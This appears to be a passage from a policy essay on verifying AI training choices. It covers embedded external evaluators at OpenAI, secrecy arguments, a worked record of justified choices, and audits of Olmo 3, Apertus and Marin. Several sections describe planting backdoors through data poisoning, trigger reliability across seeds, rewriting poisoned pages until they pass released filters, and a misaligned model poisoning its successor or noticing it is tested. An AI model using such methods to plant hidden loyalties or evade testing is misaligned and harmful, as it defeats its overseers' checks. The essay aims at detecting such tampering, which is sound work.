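| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a further test of its monitoring planned | Samples of checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records |
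| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

Apollo's access comes closest to what an auditor of training would need. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

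Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the final report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models.

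The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, but Goodfire also plans to publish some.

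Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches with information, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation goes far. This seriously limits a search for planted behaviour, because the best witness may be an employee management would not have chosen. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

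### Reasons for keeping training secret

Developers usually give two reasons for confidentiality. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted text if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit. OpenAI gave similar reasons in 2023 when it declined to describe GPT-4's training data and methods.

The concern about misuse is strongest for details that would help someone attack a system, such as gaps in a company's monitoring, and weaker for the reasons behind ordinary training choices. Commercial secrecy covers much more information. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since the company thinks the industry is moving too fast, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's market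 position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Companies seldom cite copyright as a reason for keeping training data secret, but it gives them a strong incentive to do so, because authors and publishers can use a list of sources to identify whom to sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The EU, by contrast, intended its public data summary partly to help copyright owners enforce their rights.

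Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should be able to judge the scientific questions for themselves instead of relying on reviewers' verdicts, and should have to trust only that the reviewers are not lying. She says that publishing the reviewers' evidence would let other companies copy a safety method that works, let scientists with no stake in the industry join the argument, and let readers tell good reviewers from lenient ones. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Letting other companies copy safety methods conflicts directly with Anthropic's stated aim, because a description detailed enough for a competitor to copy a training method may also help the competitor build stronger models.

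Outside review is a partial remedy for secret evidence. Anthropic showed METR the redacted parts of its 2025 report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) later judged the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report against four criteria. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer rely only on the company's word that the missing text is sensitive.

People also disagree about how far to trust METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't one. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges objects that Anthropic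 can revoke whatever authority METR has. He is right about the legal difference, since a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR has nevertheless published unwelcome conclusions, including that Anthropic's evidence on misalignment was inadequate. That counts in its favour, but it doesn't show what METR would do if it risked losing access by publishing a harsh report.

Some useful disclosures would burden developers very little. For example, publishing a hash of the training data would commit a developer to one version of it without revealing anything to a competitor, but neither the EU's Annex XI nor the two states' laws require this.

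### Does anyone ask about planted loyalties?

None of the laws mentions hidden backdoors. The closest wording in Annex XI concerns measures "to detect the unsuitability of data sources", which a careful regulator could interpret as including data poisoning. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. A model with a hidden loyalty to the developer's chief executive would not obviously have escaped the developer's control, and the law would cover it only if the loyalty could contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

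The embedded assessments have a similar gap. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It might find a loyalty planted by a rogue employee, because the model would be working against the company, but a model with a loyalty planted by the company's leaders would be doing what its developer intended. Apollo will also check whether training gave models an incentive to subvert controls, but a model can learn a narrow loyalty from examples without any such incentive.

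Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) does warn about one kind of planting, in which a misaligned model inside a company might try to poison its successor. Tests of the finished model could miss this, especially if the model can tell that someone is testing it.

Anthropic comes closest to asking the question directly. In February 2026, NDTV reported, the company wrote that it expected "behavioural backdoors produced by intentional data poisoning" to be especially difficult to catch. In its August report, it separately claimed that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" was low. In the public version, that claim fits on one page, while the argument against severe misalignment that arises by accident and goes unnoticed takes up about twelve. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section containing the claim, but they had to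 rely on Anthropic's written account. If someone senior at Anthropic had planted a loyalty, that account would have come from the organisation that person helps to run.

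## A worked record of justified choices for one training run

Even without a legal duty, developers could justify their training choices in a form that outsiders can check. In this invented example, a public research institute trains a language model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of text, then fine-tunes it on 60,000 conversations. The institute wants to convince outsiders that it made none of its choices for a hidden purpose.

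### Seven choices, each recorded in three ways

| Choice | Bare statement | Stated reason | Form outsiders can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 48,213 | Arbitrary | Hash of a lottery draw held after the institute has fixed everything else |
| Data cut-off | 31 December 2025 | Most recent text available | Last web crawl completed before a date announced in advance, with a hash of every file |
| Filter threshold | Keep pages with a quality score of at least 0.6 | Best balance of quality and quantity | Small models trained at five thresholds, with all scores published and a rule for choosing |
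| Data mixture | 70% web, 20% code, 10% academic papers | Good all-round results | Small models trained on eight mixtures, judged by the same rule |
| Fine-tuning set | 60,000 conversations | Teaches the model to follow instructions | The conversations, who or what wrote each one, and runs that leave out one group at a time |
| Grading rules | Another model grades the answers | People are too slow | The grader's weights and instructions, and every grade it gave |
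| Final saved version | Step 190,000 | Best overall | Highest average on tests named before training, with ties going to the later version |

The bare statements help someone repeat the run but don't explain it. The stated reasons are plausible, but "best overall" would fit any version the institute preferred. With the last column, outsiders can work out most of the choices themselves and compare their answers with the institute's.

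This works only if the institute does things in the right order:

1. Collect the text and the conversations, and publish a hash of both.
2. Publish the code, the tests and the rule for each remaining choice.
3. Train the small models and publish all their scores, including the bad ones.
4. Take the seed from the lottery draw.
5. Train the full model once, publish a hash of each saved version, and apply the rule to pick one.

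The small models in step 3 are comparison runs, which differ in one choice so that outsiders can see its effect. They rarely produce a clear winner. Suppose the five thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 score 51.2, 52.0, 52.9, 52.7 and 50.8, and repeating a run with another seed typically moves its score by half a point. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 are then effectively tied, and the institute could defend either. It loses that freedom if, before seeing the scores, it publishes a rule that the highest score wins, however small the lead.

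*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used a strict form of the rule for saved versions. The researchers fixed the rule before training the networks they would use to confirm their results. They then trained each network without saving any weights, and recorded a few measurements and a hash every 100 steps. They applied the rule to those measurements to choose 145 points. They retrained the networks from their seeds and saved the weights only at those points, and the program stopped if a hash did not match. A developer of large models could not afford to train everything twice, but could publish the rule and the hashes.

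### Counting the candidates

Suppose the institute secretly wants a model that favours one company's software when users ask for advice, and that one candidate model in 10,000 does this by accident. If the institute can choose freely among ten seeds, 20 saved versions, five thresholds and eight mixtures, it has

10 × 20 × 5 × 8 = 8,000 candidates.

If the property arises independently in each, the formula for rigged curves gives the chance that at least one candidate has it:

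1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^8,000 ≈ 55 per cent.

If the institute takes the seed from a lottery and fixes the rule for the saved version, 5 × 8 = 40 candidates remain and the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. If it also fixes the rules for the threshold and the mixture, one candidate remains and the chance is 0.01 per cent.

The 55 per cent is probably too high, because versions saved during the same run are too similar to count as independent tries. The search would also be expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that one chip processes 7,700 tokens a second when training their 7-billion-weight model, and they price a chip at $2 an hour. At those rates, one run on 2 trillion tokens costs about $144,000, and running all 400 combinations of seed, threshold and mixture would cost about $58 million. The 20 saved versions from each run cost almost nothing extra, so a dishonest developer would search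 those first.

Merging makes candidates even easier to produce, because developers can average the weights of several saved versions without further training, and often do. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a test of 22 such merges. One of the best was an equal average of all 13 versions from the final stretch of training. A developer who may average any subset of the 13 versions has 2^13 − 1 = 8,191 candidates from a single run, although they would be very similar. The team limited this freedom by selecting a single version first and comparing the merges with it, rather than letting them replace it automatically. The institute should likewise specify in its rule whether it may merge versions, and which ones.

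### Why the record does not stop poisoned data

These precautions reduce the number of candidate models the developer can choose from, which helps only if the hidden behaviour is rare among them. A developer can make it common by putting it into the training data. If 95 per cent of models trained on the poisoned data learn the behaviour, then a single model trained with a lottery seed and saved according to a fixed rule still has a 95 per cent chance of having it.

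Two open projects have planted harmless triggers and disclosed them. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose training data included text that teaches a model to switch language when it sees a certain sequence. All three sizes learned to switch, the larger ones more reliably. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment on a Swiss family of models. They wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, adds an odd string of characters and gets a reply in German. Each conversation appeared twice in 15 trillion tokens of training data. They also planted false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each. They published all of these examples, so outsiders know what to look for, but a dishonest developer would have left them out of the record.

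The seed can still affect how well a planted behaviour works. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on models that learned to produce a planted computer command when a rare string appeared. In one test of a model with 4 billion weights, the string triggered the command in 1.1 per cent of attempts after pretraining and 12.5 per cent after all the later stages. The 12.5 per cent is an average over three seeds, with rates from 1.9 to 22.4 per cent. Without the string, the models almost never produced the command. A developer who could pick the best of those seeds would get a backdoor about twelve times as reliable as the worst seed gave. Drawing the seed by lottery removes that choice, but the backdoor would have survived with any of the three.

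Protection against poisoned data has to come from the data entries in the record. Outsiders can read the 60,000 conversations and test the reason given for each group by fine-tuning the model with and without that group. If the institute says a group improves answers about politics, but fine-tuning on it doesn't improve them, the reason is wrong. But a poisoner can hide 1,000 poisoned conversations among thousands of useful ones, and the group will still pass this test.

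### What Olmo 3 justifies

Some developers already publish much of what the invented institute would. Three of the fullest public records cover Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Apertus from Switzerland's federal technology institutes and national supercomputing centre, and Marin, an open project that documents its work as it happens.

The Olmo team has strong evidence for its pretraining mixture. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixtures, and used the results to predict which mixture would score best. Their rule of thumb is five tiny models per category of text, so 24 web topics would need about 120 models. In tests on models with a billion weights, the chosen mixture of web topics improved the average result, though results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse.

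For the next stage, they tested each candidate dataset by training on 5 billion tokens of it plus 5 billion of ordinary web text, and compared the result with training on web text alone. They ran 80 similar tests on 25 mathematics sources and kept five. They also used such tests to set a quality threshold of 0.6 for one collection of web pages, which kept the top 2.83 per cent. They report that the filtered pages raised scores in three areas by about 2 points over ordinary web text. This gain is a good reason to include the pages, but it doesn't show why 0.6 was better than 0.5.

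The evidence for the fine-tuning data is uneven. Adding one set of instruction-following examples raised the score on a test of that skill from 35.7 to 70.4, which is hard to put down to chance. But the team included at least part of every dataset it tested because each was generally helpful on at least one evaluation. That is a very low bar. With nine evaluations, a useless dataset that was equally likely to raise or lower each score would pass with probability

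1 − (1/2)^9 ≈ 99.8 per cent,

if the scores moved independently. When the team replaced the code examples in its base mix with a set from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, eight of the nine scores fell and the average dropped from 39.2 to 34.5. The final fine-tuning set still has 113,777 prompts from that source. There may be a good reason, since a dataset can help more in combination with others, but the published comparison doesn't supply it.

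Other models wrote most of the answers in this set. The team tried to remove inherited slants by filtering out examples that mentioned other developers or reflected "Chinese political values", but such a filter catches only the slants the team thought of.

The grading rules for reinforcement learning are mostly easy to check. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and a program has to pass a set of tests. For open-ended conversation, Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. Anyone can download the grader and repeat the scoring with the published instructions. However, Alibaba has not released the grader's training data, so outsiders can't trace where its preferences came from, and reinforcement learning would pass some of them on to the model being trained.

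The choice of the final saved version is the hardest to check. After the first round of fine-tuning, the team narrowed the candidates with test scores, compared them on "vibe-test" questions, and released a weighted merge of two versions. Informal impressions are a normal way to catch faults that benchmarks miss, but nobody can rerun them. The team also ran five major rounds of tests on its data for the middle stage of training and published results for three. It gives no reason for its web page cut-off date of 31 December 2024.

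### What Apertus and Marin justify

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested their main changes to Apertus's design one at a time on models with 1.5 billion weights. A model twice that size, with the successful changes combined, matched the baseline's final error with 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens. They also replayed the exact data from the start of an earlier Olmo model's training, and again needed fewer tokens to reach the same error. This second test is especially useful evidence because they did not choose the data.

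To choose data for the later stages, the team compared eight mixtures, which scored between 44.7 and 45.4 per cent on average. Differences this small might change with another seed. The team writes that replacing one English dataset with another "consistently improved results". Readers can question this claim only because the team published the scores, in which the replacement raised the average from 44.7 to 44.9 per cent in one comparison and slightly lowered it in the two others. The team later repeated most of the tests on a larger model, which may have given better support for the claim.

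Some of the other choices follow a clear rule. If a website's instructions to crawlers in January 2025 barred AI companies, the team also removed its pages from every earlier crawl, which removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens. Other choices have a purpose but no supporting test. The team removed the 5 per cent of documents in each language that its classifiers rated most toxic, but its description of the filter includes no comparison run to support that figure. It changed the seed for the data order between stages to avoid repeating the same order, which explains why it needed a new seed but not why it chose that one. It also suspects that the peak learning rate it set for the largest model was too low, and says it had no time to try more values at that scale.

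Marin's records are strongest on mistakes and changes of plan. Marin opens a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub for each experiment, and its *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of these pages to run logs and conclusions. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept the 32-billion-weight model's run going on most days, so even a small team can keep a detailed record.

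The error kept jumping during that run, and three adjustments failed to stop it. After 80,000 steps, two attempts at recovery also failed, and the team then changed part of the model's design, which worked. Marin later discovered that its final-stage data contained questions from a mathematics benchmark, and that its shuffling method may have left related examples close together. It went back to step 160,000, changed both the mathematics data and the shuffle, and published the scores from before and after. The new version did much better on mathematics and code, but because the team made both changes at once, we can't tell from the benchmark scores how much each contributed.

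### What a full re-run would cost

A government or a large company can afford to repeat the final training, but most critics cannot. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their larger Olmo model cost $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. The largest Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours, and its makers think a realistic repeat would take 8.8 million (90 days on 4,096 chips). At the same hourly price, that is $12 million to $18 million. Marin gives no cost, but its model is as large as Olmo's and trained on slightly more text, so a rough figure is $2.5 million.

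| Final run | Choices supported by comparison runs | Choices mainly reported | Approximate cost to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Pretraining mixture, many added datasets | Data cut-off, part of the choice of saved version | $2.75 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | Model design, later data mixtures | Toxicity cut-off, highest learning rate at full size | $12–18 million |
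| Marin, 32 billion weights | Final-stage data and shuffle, changed together | Opening mixture, carried over from a smaller model | $2.5 million |

These figures do not include the comparison runs. Ai2's *omai compute now live* estimates that exploratory work makes up 82 per cent of some training efforts. If that were true of Olmo 3, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million, and checking every reason would cost more than four times as much as checking the final run. Outsiders can save money by repeating only a few comparisons of their own choosing, preferably close ones, where the developer had the most freedom to pick the result it wanted.

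### Where the DES comparison breaks down

The comparison with DES fits the problem of selection well, but it fails in three important ways.

Outsiders can test an S-box exhaustively. A program can check IBM's limit on repeated output differences in less than a second by comparing 2,016 pairs of inputs for each S-box, or 16,128 for all eight. A language model has far too many possible inputs for such a test.

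There are also no agreed criteria that a model must meet to be free of backdoors. IBM could design its S-box criteria around a known attack, but a comparable rule for a model is hard to write. A rule that no short string may sharply change the model's behaviour would reject models without backdoors, because a name, a line of code or a request to answer in French should change the reply. It would also miss a loyalty that has no fixed trigger.

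Finally, the reasons for data choices are empirical. A reader can follow the argument that IBM's criteria force more S-boxes to be active, and it holds for every key. A filter threshold is chosen because certain small models scored better with it on certain tests, which may not be true of a larger model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues saw a difference between model sizes in their own run. Models usually improve noticeably when the learning rate falls at the end of training, and their smaller model did, but the larger one showed no such jump. Even a sound reason of this kind is about the model's quality rather than its security. When Biham and Shamir changed one entry in an S-box, the attack became much easier, whereas changing a filter threshold would make the model slightly better or worse without showing whether it had a backdoor.

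### Reasons invented afterwards

Anyone can make up a respectable reason for a choice after making it, so the institute publishes its rules first. A dated rule can't have been written to fit the result, unless the institute rehearsed. It could train several models in secret, find one it likes, and then announce the rules that produce it. The lottery seed prevents this for accidental properties, because the official run will use a different seed from the rehearsals and have different accidents. It does not help against poisoned data, which would have much the same effect in the rehearsals and the official run.

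Forecasts are another safeguard. Before training a model with 129 billion weights, Marin published a predicted final error of 2.252, and the finished run had a lower error (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). For an earlier model with 25 billion weights, FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports a forecast within 0.2 per cent. A good forecast is evidence that the developer understood its recipe in advance rather than making up the explanation later. But it is almost no help in ruling out poisoning. The 420,000 poisoned tokens that were enough for Souly and colleagues would be 0.00007 per cent of the earlier model's training data, far too little to affect the average error noticeably.

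Real runs also need decisions that nobody planned. Marin writes that its smaller model's training phases "were not planned in advance", and its larger run would have failed if the team had stuck to the original design. Each such decision gives a developer more freedom. Three of them, each with two defensible options, would turn the institute's 40 candidates into 320 and raise its chance of finding the hidden property from 0.4 per cent to about 3 per cent. The institute can limit this freedom by publishing its reason for each change before it sees the effect, and by taking a new seed for the data order from another lottery draw, so that it can't try both options in secret and keep the one it prefers.

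A reason invented afterwards can still be useful if it is testable. If the institute says that 0.6 is the best threshold, outsiders can check this by training small models at 0.5 and 0.7, whatever the institute's real motive was. If the claim holds up, they know that the choice had a legitimate benefit, though not that this benefit was the reason for it.

### Do full records help attackers?

A detailed record can help outsiders who want to poison a model. Ettinger and colleagues released the classifier that scores web pages for quality, and the Apertus team released its toxicity classifiers. Someone who wants a poisoned page in the training data can rewrite it until it passes these classifiers.

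The institute largely avoids this problem for the current model by collecting its text and publishing the hash before it releases the filter, so nobody can use the filter to get a page into that collection. The next model is at risk if the institute collects new text and reuses the same filter. The institute could change the filter each time, or wait to publish it until it has collected the text for the next model. Waiting delays outside checks, but a hash of the filter published at the start would still prove that the institute had not altered it in the meantime.

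Keeping the filter secret also gives less protection than it seems to. The attack by Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, so a poisoner who knows nothing about the filter can post thousands of varied pages and expect some to get through. Insiders can read the filter anyway, and a public record makes it easier for others to catch them.

The objection is stronger for some parts of the record than for others. Publishing IBM's criteria would have revealed an attack that worked on other companies' ciphers. Publishing a seed, a data mixture or a rule for choosing the saved version reveals no such attack. But a list of poisoned examples that the institute's filter missed would reveal one, so the institute has good reason to withhold the list until it has fixed the filter.
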